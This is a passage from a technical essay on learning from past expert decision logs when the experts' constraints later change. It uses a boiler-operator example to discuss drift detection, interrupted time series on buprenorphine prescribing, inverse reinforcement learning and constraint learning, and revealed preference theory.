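Age is also only a rough guide to which records are stale. Chen and colleagues compared the orders most associated with each diagnosis in 2009 and in 2012, scoring their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). Chemotherapy scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. Because of the swine flu pandemic, the 2009 pneumonia orders included many virus tests, isolation orders and prescriptions for an antiviral drug. By 2012 antibiotics had replaced them. Weighting all records by a single half-life would discount the chemotherapy orders, most of which were still sound, as fast as the pandemic orders. It would also give the 2009 records almost no weight if a similar pandemic arrived years later.

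Giving older records less weight affects rare events most. Suppose a boiler's feed pump fails once every two years. With a four-month half-life, all past failures together average about a quarter of the weight of one new record. Before any weighting, Chen and colleagues' program had already removed much of the rare material by ignoring items that occurred fewer than 256 times. This cut more than 27,000 items to about 3,000 while keeping 95% of the entries, which is sensible for predicting ordinary days but not for learning what experts do in an emergency.

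Older data can even be slightly better than recent data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, trained a model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and predicted deaths in 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with 2013 and 0.878 with 2017. These models predicted outcomes, which probably change more slowly than doctors' decisions.

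Weighting by age also works badly when people keep their habits after a constraint has gone. If the boiler operators start using higher loads on the day the new valve arrives, the new entries outweigh the old ones after four months. But if they keep choosing 60, the newest and most heavily weighted entries will still reflect the old limit. Such delays are common in medicine, where new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice, according to *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (2025).

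### Detecting a change in the decisions

Change-point detection looks for the dates on which a stream of data starts to behave differently. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which the analyst compares a reference period with a recent one, calculates a measure of the difference, $D_t$, and reports a change when $D_t$ exceeds a threshold. Other detectors check for a rise in a model's prediction errors (*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, 2025).

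A detector run on a decision log should compare actions taken in similar situations. Suppose boiler operators meet demand up to a limit of 60. In summer, demand is 40 on 80% of days and 100 on the rest, and in winter the shares are reversed. The average load rises from 44 to 56, although the operators' rule has not changed. A detector that tracks the average raises a false alarm every autumn, while one that compares days with equal demand does not. Neither would detect the new valve at a plant where demand never exceeded 60, because the old limit never affected a decision there.

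*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) tests its method on sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring changes. These types of change need different treatment. A new valve may change the load overnight, but operators may only gradually lose the habit of opening the bypass. If a change recurs every winter, the analyst should keep last winter's records, even if they seem out of date in summer.

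The log may also change for reasons unrelated to the experts' options. At Stanford, between 29% and 41% of the clinicians who placed orders in a given year had placed none the year before. Chen and colleagues also mention that diagnosis codes shifted from pneumonia to sepsis, and that one laboratory test for respiratory viruses replaced another. Recalculating the change using only clinicians who appear both before and after it would rule out staff turnover as the cause, but not a change of codes.

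Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, recovered changes in priorities without telling their method when any rule had changed. They used American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020, which show who was on the waiting list when each liver became available and who received it. Each patient $a$ on the list has eight features $x_t[a]$, such as age and blood test results, and the model assumes that

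$$P(a_t = a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, \rho_t \cdot x_t[a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\, \rho_t \cdot x_t[a']}}$$

Here $\rho_t$ holds the weights on the features at time $t$, and $\alpha$ measures how strictly the choice follows them. In the model, the weights vary around an average, $\beta_t$, which tends to move in small steps. The method searches for histories of $\beta_t$ that make the actual allocations likely.

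Two blood measures, creatinine and a clotting measure called INR, mattered least in 2000. Their importance rose over the following years, fell towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. These changes fit the history of the rules. A severity score that relies heavily on both measures came into use in 2002. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for conditions the score misses, such as liver cancer, until a cap limited them in 2015.

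The match is imperfect because bilirubin is also part of the score, but its importance didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues also measure importance as a share of the total, so one feature's importance can appear to fall only because another's has risen.

In simulations of a decision-maker whose priorities switched abruptly, the proposed method, which lets the weights move gradually, had an average error of 0.150. One fixed model for the whole period had an error of 0.262, and finding change points and fitting a separate model to each of five segments had an error of 0.294. Each separate model had less data and used no information from neighbouring segments. Change points are useful for deciding where to look, but splitting the log at them can produce larger errors than ignoring the change.

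*Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in records of water releases from Lake Como, where the operator's intentions changed over decades under outside pressures. A new limit on releases could cause the same kind of shift, and you couldn't tell from the date of the shift whether the intentions or the limits had changed.

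### Using a known date

When an analyst already knows the date of a new law, tool or supply, the change can serve as a natural experiment. An interrupted time series fits a straight line to the months before the date and allows the line to jump and change slope there:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$D_t$ is 0 before the date $t_0$ and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_2$ is the jump and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope.

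*The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* used this method to study the end of the X-waiver for buprenorphine. In the year before, Massachusetts had about 62,000 prescriptions a month. The estimated immediate change was −1,144 prescriptions a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −4,084 to 1,795, which makes an immediate rise of more than about 3% unlikely. A gradual rise is harder to rule out. At the upper end of the interval for the slope, monthly prescriptions after a year would have been over 6,000, or about a tenth, above the old trend.

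The unit of counting also matters. Emergency physicians wrote 31% fewer prescriptions in the year after the waiver ended, but their median prescription grew from 21 to 28 days, so the smaller number of prescriptions could have covered nearly as much treatment.

National figures on buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction, show that lifting a constraint can change one decision a lot and another very little. University of Michigan's *It’s easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed the drug in December 2023, 11,500 more than a year earlier. The Dayton Daily News gives the increases as 27% for prescribers and about 2% for patients, and lists insurance, price, pharmacies without stock and stigma among the remaining barriers. Models trained on records from 2022 would soon have been out of date about which clinicians prescribe the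 drug, but still nearly right about how many patients receive it.

Other changes around the same date can confuse the comparison. The law that ended the waiver also required anyone renewing a licence for controlled drugs to take eight hours of training on substance use. A rule from April 2021 had already let clinicians treat up to 30 patients without the waiver's training, so the 2023 law removed only what was left of the constraint.

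*Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed communities in four states after the 2021 rule. By May 2022, the number of waivered clinicians who prescribed the drug was 3.2% higher than expected in Kentucky and 6.9% lower in Ohio, with no overall change in Massachusetts or New York. Dropping a training requirement is very unlikely to have stopped clinicians in Ohio from prescribing, so something else had probably changed there, and the same could be true of Kentucky.

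A comparison group helps because outside influences often affect it too. The Michigan Opioid Collaborative, which offers clinicians free consultations and training, reached the state's counties at different times from 2017. According to the University of Michigan, the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after the program reached a county, but not in counties still waiting for it. The study of mobile phones in Kerala used the same design. The rise in Michigan came while the waiver was still in force, so lack of support had also been limiting treatment.

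### Asking the people who made the decisions

The people who kept the log can often explain in a sentence a change that a detector can only flag. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, give the example of 10 North, a ward that everyone at a hospital knows as the cancer ward. A developer might identify cancer patients by their beds on that ward. If a pipe burst and the patients spent two months on 10 South, treatment on both wards would seem to change suddenly in the data.

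Rossetti and colleagues advise developers to plot each field over time and ask nurses which protocols applied and whether those protocols changed during the years the logs cover. They also recommend asking how the software worked. Some hospitals have nurses record only abnormal findings, while others require them to confirm normal ones, so a switch between these policies could look like a change in care. This advice is based on experience, and they did not test it.

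An interview can examine single decisions in more depth. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to study how experts handle unusual incidents. The expert describes one incident, and the interviewer goes through it several times. In the early passes, the interviewer establishes what happened and when the expert had to make decisions. In later passes, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they wanted to achieve, what else they considered, and what a less experienced person would have done. In the last pass, the interviewer changes some of the facts and asks what the expert would have done.

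These what-if questions are the most likely to expose a constraint. Suppose demand was 100 one day and the boiler operator chose 60. If an interviewer asks what other options there were, the operator may say there were none, because nobody would have considered 100 with that valve. An interviewer who already suspects the valve can get a more useful answer by asking, "What would you have set with a new valve?" One who doesn't suspect it can ask, "What would have had to be different for you to choose 100?"

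The method's focus on unusual incidents is a drawback here, since the crack affected every ordinary day. An interviewer looking for lapsed constraints should choose routine cases from the log, including similar days before and after a suspected change. The interviewer should read the manuals and maintenance records first, to save the expert's time for what nobody wrote down.

Experts' answers still need checking, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. An expert's decisions are less arbitrary than the shoppers' choices, but an operator who has opened the bypass for years may also give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

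People can also identify a real constraint but overestimate its effect. Before 2023, many blamed the waiver for how few patients received buprenorphine. One estimate, extrapolated from France, suggested that removing such restrictions could prevent more than 30,000 overdose deaths a year. Yet treatment hardly increased in the first year after the waiver ended.

It is therefore best to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it against the log. If the crack explains the low loads, as the operator says, loads on high-demand days should have been higher before the valve cracked. If they weren't, the operator may be giving the official reason for an older habit.

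### What to record with a decision

Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if the log stored a little more when the expert made the decision.

| Field | Boiler entry | What it shows later |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | Loads up to 60 | The operator didn't reject 100 but had no safe way to choose it |
| Information seen | Demand, pressure, vibration at 14:05 | Why the load fell at 14:10 |
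| Reason | Cracked valve | Which entries depended on the crack |
| Expiry | When the valve is replaced; review in six months | When to stop copying the load |

The liver transplant records already contain the first field, because the waiting list shows who else could have received each organ. Hüyük and colleagues needed it to estimate how the decision-makers weighed one patient against another. The second field should record when the information reached the expert, whereas the AI Clinician's data listed laboratory results by the time the sample was taken.

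Extra fields take time, and nurses already enter about one item a minute on average. Compulsory fields can also produce false data. Rossetti and colleagues describe software that requires a nurse to enter a value before continuing, even when none of the choices applies to the patient. It would be better for the software to save the available options and displayed information automatically, and to ask for a reason only when the expert departs from the usual course. Voluntary notes deserve particular attention, because Rossetti and colleagues cite evidence that nurses' optional comments and unusually frequent checks can predict a patient's decline up to 48 hours before the vital signs change.

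*Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making* (2025) discusses when medical data and models should count as expired. For a decision, an event such as "when the valve is replaced" is usually a better expiry than a date, because nobody knows in advance when the replacement will happen. The review date is a backup in case nobody reports the event. With this expiry field, a decision's weight need not depend on its age, so a three-year-old chemotherapy order can keep its full weight even if a load setting from yesterday has lost all of its weight.

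An expired entry can still be useful. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that when goals or the weights on constraints change, once-good records can become wrong demonstrations, and their rewards may need reinterpretation. The old boiler entries no longer show which load to choose, but they may still show how much steam the boiler produces at a load of 40 or 60.

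Experts can note when a constraint will expire only if they are aware of it. A fisherman in Kerala in 1996 probably would not have written that he would sell at home only until he had a phone, so an analyst reading his log today would need to find out when the phones arrived.

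## Telling a constraint from a preference

If the boiler's operator has retired and nobody recorded the crack, an analyst may have only the log, which shows a load of 60 on every day of high demand. The operator may have wanted more steam but been unable to produce it safely, or may have preferred a load of 60. The repaired boiler should run differently in the two cases, but the log may fit both equally well.

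### Two operators with the same log

Measure the load $x$ in tens of units, and suppose the operator's reward is

$$r_1(x) = 20x - x^2$$

This rises until $x = 10$ and then falls, because beyond that point extra fuel costs more than the extra steam is worth. The cracked valve imposes the limit $x \le 6$. The reward is still rising at 6, so the operator chooses 6. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, is the charge per unit of load that would make the operator stop there even without the limit. It has to cancel the slope of the reward at that point:

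$$\lambda = r_1'(6) = 20 - 2 \times 6 = 8$$

Now take a second operator who has a sound valve but dislikes high loads, perhaps because of the noise. This operator's reward is

$$r_2(x) = r_1(x) - 8x = 12x - x^2$$

which is highest at exactly 6. Both operators would fill a log with the same entries.

With a valve that is safe up to 12, the first operator moves to 10 and the second stays at 6. If $r_1$ is the right reward, a system that stays at 6 earns 84 instead of 100. If $r_2$ is right, a system that moves to a load of 10 earns 20 instead of 36, which is also a loss of 16.

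A single past period with a limit of 7 would have separated the two, because the first operator would have moved up to 7. A period with a limit of 5 would have been useless, since both would have chosen 5. Even the limit of 7 leaves a lot open. Any reward of the form

$$r(x) = 12x - x^2 + cx, \qquad c \ge 0$$

fits a choice of 6 under a limit of 6, and its peak is at $6 + c/2$. Seeing the operator choose 7 under a limit of 7 only shows that $c$ is at least 2. To find $c$ itself, the analyst needs a period when the operator stopped short of the limit. The preference must also have stayed the same throughout, and years at 60 may have reduced the operator's wish for more (an adaptive preference).

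An operator's slips can also help distinguish a constraint from a preference. An operator who likes 6 best and sometimes misses should land on 5 and 7 about equally often, since $r_2$ is 35 at both, whereas one with a hard limit at 6 misses only downwards. Twitter's engineers reasoned similarly when they took the cluster of tweets just under 140 characters as a sign of the limit. But one-sided slips rule out only a smooth preference, because somebody who didn't mind 60 but hated anything above it would leave the same record.

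### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even without constraints, because different rewards can explain the same log. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any log. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as doubling a reward or adding a constant to it, because they change no decision.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It assigns each situation $s$ a number $\eta(s)$ and adds $\eta(s) - \gamma\,\eta(s')$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for $\eta$ of the starting situation. The best policy is the same with or without them, so we can't tell from the log whether they are part of the reward.

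Shaping can become harmful when actions have new consequences. Suppose one firing heats a cold boiler, which then stays hot. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, with $\eta = 10$ for hot and 0 for cold. Shaping subtracts 9 from the reward at the firing step and adds 1 at every later step. Those additions are worth 10 from the next step on, or 9 after discounting, so they cancel the subtraction exactly. Now suppose a weaker burner succeeds only half the time. If the learned reward attaches the −9 to the act of firing, a single attempt loses 9 and gains back only 4.5 on average, which gives the learner a reason to leave the boiler cold that the operator never had.

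Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards fit an expert's behaviour when there are limits as well. In their model, each limit caps the average of some cost, such as fuel use, and the expert chooses with some randomness. They prove that an expert under such limits behaves exactly like an unlimited expert who pays a charge for each cost, as in the boiler calculation. Every reward that fits can then be written as

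$$r = r_0 + \text{shaping} + \sum_i c_i \times \text{cost}_i - \text{penalties on untried actions}, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

where $r_0$ would explain the behaviour if there were no limits, and the sum covers only the limits that were binding. For the boiler, $r_0$ is $12x - x^2$ and the sum is $cx$. The last term means that an action the expert never took could be slightly worse than the chosen one or disastrous. It disappears if the expert takes every action at least occasionally.

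Their smallest example has two actions, worth 0 and 2. The expert picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, which would mean choosing the better one 88% of the time. A limit holds it to 75%. An analyst who doesn't know about the limit infers that the actions differ in value by

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

instead of 2. One who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

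Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to new conditions only if the method identifies it up to a constant. Their guarantee covers every level of the limits and all small changes in the consequences of actions. Carrying a reward over to a plant with one new valve requires less than that, but it still requires knowing $c$.

### Telling the learner about the limits

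An analyst can identify the reward by considering fewer candidates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this works if the expert's choices are random enough and no combination of the reward terms amounts to shaping, a multiple of a limited cost, or a mixture of the two. For the boiler, the condition on reward terms excludes any reward with a separate weight on the load. The analyst can therefore meet it only by assuming in advance that the logs don't come from the second operator, whose dislike of high loads is such a weight.

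They tested the theory on a simulated grid of 36 cells, two of which carried a reward. The expert could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. The set of candidate rewards that covered only the 20 edge cells met the condition, but the set that covered all 36 cells did not. The table shows how far each learned reward fell short of the expert's score.

| Learner told about the limits | Cells that could carry a reward | Loss under the old limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
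|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yes | 36 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| No | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Knowing the limits mattered much more than narrowing the candidates. The two learners that didn't know the limits swapped ranks once the limits were removed. The one with all 36 cells had enough freedom to encode the limits in its reward, so it did well while they were in force and worst once they were gone. Anyone comparing the two under the old limits would have picked the wrong one. More data would not have changed this, since all four learned from an exact description of the expert's behaviour.

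### Inferring the limit from a known reward

Most analysts of old logs do not have a list of the constraints. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, also called inverse constraint learning, tries to recover them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward, whereas *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines inverse constraint learning as inferring an unknown constraint when the reward is known.

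*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a model of what the expert would do without the constraint. In this model, a course of action $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. Adding a constraint rules out some courses of action and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that rules out the largest share of the model's probability without ruling out anything the expert did.

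Suppose the model predicts that an unconstrained operator would choose a load of 40 on 10% of high-demand days, 60 on 20%, 80 on 30% and 100 on 40%. The log has ten high-demand days, some at 40 and the rest at 60.

1. Forbidding 100 would make each logged choice $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times as probable, while forbidding 80 would make it only $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as probable. The method forbids 100.
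2. It then forbids 80 as well. Each choice is now $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times as probable as at the start, and the ten days together are about 170,000 times as probable.
3. It can't forbid 40 or 60, because both occur in the log, so it stops.

In larger problems, the method also needs a threshold for stopping early, because otherwise the best-fitting constraint would forbid everything missing from the log. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated tests, false constraints increased with a lower threshold and decreased with more demonstrations. The method missed a forbidden diagonal move that no sensible agent would have made even if it were allowed.

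They then tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed point on the far side of an obstacle, using a reward learned from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three places where there was nothing. A plant could use the same design if it has records from a period whose limits are known. It would learn the reward from those records, then use the method to look for whatever limited the operators in the other period. Records from after the repair would work only if the operators had changed their habits by then.

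The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If the older records included a single day at 80 from after the repair, the method would infer that 80 had never been forbidden. The analyst therefore has to find the date of the change before using it.

The probability formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the approach to actions with random outcomes and estimate the expert's risk tolerance along with the constraint. That would matter for the boiler, where a load of 60 could be due to a bad valve or an unusually cautious operator.

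### Learning constraints with a neural network

Checking every state and action separately is impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 if an action seems permitted and near 0 if it seems forbidden. Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated agent learns to maximize the known reward while almost never taking actions that $\zeta$ marks as forbidden. Then the method adjusts $\zeta$, raising it for what the expert did and lowering it for what the agent did. If the agent earns more than the expert by taking a shortcut, $\zeta$ falls along the shortcut, and the agent has to find another way in the next round. An extra term pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere to limit the number of constraints.

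In tests on two simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards, the hidden rule forbade going more than three units back. Agents trained with the method matched the expert. The learned constraint also worked for a different robot and for one with two of its four legs disabled. Two comparison methods produced constraints so broad that agents obeying them earned less reward than agents that ignored the rule.

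Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, which the expert never breaks. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) deals with soft constraints, which allow some violation as long as the total stays within a limit. Anwar and colleagues' method also needs a simulator for the agent to practise in. They would like a version that works from logs alone, and give plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build.

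### What a known reward assumes

The need for a known reward is a more serious limitation when the goal is to tell a constraint from a preference, because the analyst's choice of reward determines the answer. An analyst who supplies $r_1$ for the boiler will infer a limit at 60, because the model predicts higher loads and the log has none. An analyst who supplies $r_2$ will have little reason to infer a limit, because the model already predicts loads around 60.

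In one test by Anwar and colleagues, an agent was supposed to travel round a track and earned points for each marked tile it entered, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth onto the same tile. The method learned a constraint against this from an expert who went round the track properly. One could equally say that there was no constraint and the reward was badly written. The distinction makes no difference to controlling the agent, but it would matter to an engineer who later wanted to know which constraints were safe to remove.

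Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, study cases like a delivery vehicle whose route depends on its fuel as well as on the driver's preferences. Sensors record the fuel used, but the analyst knows neither the reward nor the fuel limit. Their method imitates the driver and requires the imitator to use no more fuel on average than the driver did. This is sensible while the tank stays the same size. If the company fits a bigger tank, the imitator will still keep to the old consumption, and it would do the same if the driver had used little fuel only because they liked short routes.

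In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) observe that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods look for the smallest set. They also warn that methods that evaluate whole runs can be far too cautious. If a network gives each of 100 steps a 95% chance of being permitted, the whole run gets $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Their method evaluates each step separately, so the agent can return to safety after an uncertain step. It still estimates safety by how closely a situation resembles the demonstrations, and the old log contains no situation similar to a boiler at 100.

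### Constraints that depend on the old equipment

Even with the right reward, a learned constraint may reflect the expert's equipment as much as the danger. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a tree, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A careful driver is never 30 metres from the tree at that speed, because a crash would then be unavoidable without swerving. The log therefore contains no such situations, just as it contains no crashes.

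The failure set contains the situations where something has already gone wrong. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of situations from which failure can no longer be reliably avoided. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning can't distinguish between them. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, so both constraints lead to the same best policies. If the expert's behaviour covers every safe situation and the learner solves its problem exactly, the learned constraint is the tube.

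They checked this on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change speed and direction sharply, and the other was more sluggish. From about 200 demonstrations of each version, the method learned a constraint that resembled the tube they had calculated separately. The sluggish car's constraint was larger, although the obstacle was the same.

The size of the tube determines whether the constraint transfers. With brakes twice as strong, the car can stop in 20 metres, but a constraint learned from the old brakes still forbids being 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed. Qadri and colleagues show by argument that moving a constraint from a less agile machine to a more agile one makes the new machine too cautious. Most equipment upgrades go in that direction. A constraint learned from a machine agile enough to avoid the obstacle at the last moment does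 transfer to a clumsier one, because it describes only the obstacle, and the clumsier machine's stopping distance can be calculated separately.

This may explain the successful transfers Anwar and colleagues reported. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers usually test on agile systems, for which the failure set and the tube are nearly the same. The robot with two disabled legs was also presumably clumsier than the one used for the demonstrations.

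As a remedy, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only what all of them avoided. With the old and new brakes, this would allow being 30 metres from the tree but still forbid hitting it. They have not tested this. The method also needs demonstrations from the better machine, and a plant that already has good records from its new valve has less need for the old records.

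### Separating preferences from mistakes

The limit of 7 distinguished the two operators because we assumed each chose whatever maximized their own reward. A third operator might prefer 60 but always run the boiler at the highest permitted load because a manager once insisted on it. This operator would also have moved to 7, and would raise the load again if the limit rose further.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this problem in general. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and bad habits. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner may ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Behaviour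 alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, even for an analyst who can predict the person perfectly in every situation. They also apply an earlier result to show that any policy an AI system follows without knowing the reward will, under some reward, lose at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

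- The operator wants nothing and does what the log shows regardless.
- The operator wants exactly what the log shows, in every situation, and always gets it.
- The operator wants to avoid exactly what the log shows, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Each of these explanations needs little more than the policy and a line or two of code. A believable account would be longer. For example, the operator might want steam and fear accidents, but have been too cautious since a near miss years ago. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. The reversed version describes a person who wants accidents but reliably fails to cause them.

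Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages the paper treats as reasonable. The paper's claim that a believable account must be more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The paper supports it with evidence of how varied human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. They cite a promising first attempt that starts by assuming the planner is rational apart from random slips, then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

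For an expert log, modest assumptions remove most of the ambiguity. Assuming that a boiler operator can read a gauge and doesn't want an explosion is enough to rule out the three absurd explanations. The operator who follows every limit upwards remains plausible, since obeying a manager is ordinary behaviour. An analyst could ask the operator, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

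### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any assumption about how an expert turns preferences into actions will be somewhat inaccurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far real behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

Some errors do little harm. In the example with a 75% limit, an analyst who underestimates the expert's randomness by half will infer a difference of 0.55 instead of 1.10, but will still rank the actions correctly. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the reward. A slightly wrong discount rate or model of what actions lead to can cause such errors. The burner example shows how, since shaping that cancels under one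 set of consequences does not cancel under another. These are worst cases, and the typical error may be much smaller.

A wrong belief about the options available is called choice set misspecification. In the boiler example, the log can show that the analyst's assumed limit is too low, but not that it is too high. Suppose the true limit was 6. If the analyst believes it was 5, the log contradicts this on the first day, because the operator chose 6. If the analyst believes it was 7, the operator seems to have stopped short of the limit by choice. The analyst then concludes that the operator liked 6 best, and the repaired boiler forgoes 16. An analyst who isn't sure of the old limit should therefore conclude only that the operator wanted at least 60.

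## What past choices show about what people value

Even an analyst who knows an old limit exactly needs further assumptions to work out what people value. Suppose a woman worked on a company's boiler crew for twenty years and never applied to be shift supervisor, a post the company closed to women throughout that time. The company now allows women to hold the post, and it trains a system on its old personnel records to suggest vacancies to staff. The system never suggests the post to her. Her record would look the same whether she had wanted the post all along, had once wanted it and then stopped, or had never wanted it.

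Anyone who infers her values from her record relies on four premises:

1. She chose the best option she believed was available.
2. We know which options she believed were available.
3. Her preferences did not depend on the constraint.
4. What she preferred is what she valued.

### Revealed preference

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces the economists' version of this inference to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Nobody could measure utility, so Samuelson tried to use only observable choices instead. In the resulting theory, a person reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$ by choosing $x$ when $y$ was available. The main requirement is consistency, meaning that someone who has picked $x$ over $y$ should not pick $y$ on another occasion when $x$ is available. By 1967 economists could turn a finite list of consistent choices into a utility function, which gives each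 option a score. They now use such functions to predict choices from sets of options people have not yet faced.

Past choices are a risky guide to future ones once a constraint has been lifted. Suppose a worker who could not become a supervisor chose the boiler crew over the packing hall, and the packing hall over cleaning. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for those jobs fit her choices, but the supervisor's post could score 10 or −10, because it was never an option. Under a strict application of revealed preference theory, her choices are therefore no evidence of whether she wanted the post, and it would be wrong to count each supervisor vacancy she let pass as a choice against it.

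Some economists go further and define preferences as patterns of choice. Under that definition, we can't ask whether somebody chose what they preferred. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) was an early critique of merging the two.

### Choosing politely

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, attacked the consistency requirement as well, with an example that bears on the first premise. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Write $x$ for taking nothing, $y$ and $z$ for the apples, and $C$ for what the guest chooses from each set:

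$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}$$

The guest wanted an apple both times but was too polite to take the last one. The choices alone would imply that the guest preferred nothing to the apple the first time and the apple to nothing the second. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

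Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply that a norm can be treated as a constraint. They list the options the norm forbids in each situation and require the chosen option to be the best of those that remain. When the basket holds one apple, good manners forbid taking it, so the guest must choose $x$, and that choice shows nothing about the guest's taste for apples. The choice from the fuller basket shows that the guest likes them. The first premise still holds if "available" means "available without breaking the norm".

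This works only if the analyst learns about the norm from some other source. Sen made a similar point. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on what a norm may forbid, so an analyst could explain any record by declaring that a norm had forbidden every option except the chosen one, and would learn nothing from it. At the plant, the boiler crew may have thought it improper to seek promotion ahead of a more senior colleague. The worker would then have had two reasons not to apply, the bar and the norm, and the norm would have remained after the bar ended.

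A very broad definition of preference can also protect the first premise. According to Beck, the philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences in economics to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning rankings that reflect everything the person considers relevant. On this view, people can't choose against their preferences, so the premise is true almost by definition. But the ranking then also reflects manners, duty and fear, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

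### What people thought they could choose

The standard objection to inferring preferences from choices, made by Hausman and others, is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what Sam will eat next.

This difficulty remains even with an accurate history of the rules. Suppose the company had opened the supervisor's post in the worker's fifteenth year but told only the managers. An analyst who looked up the date would find five years of vacancies that the worker could have applied for, and might conclude that she preferred the crew. Or there may never have been a written rule, only a general belief that women would not be considered.

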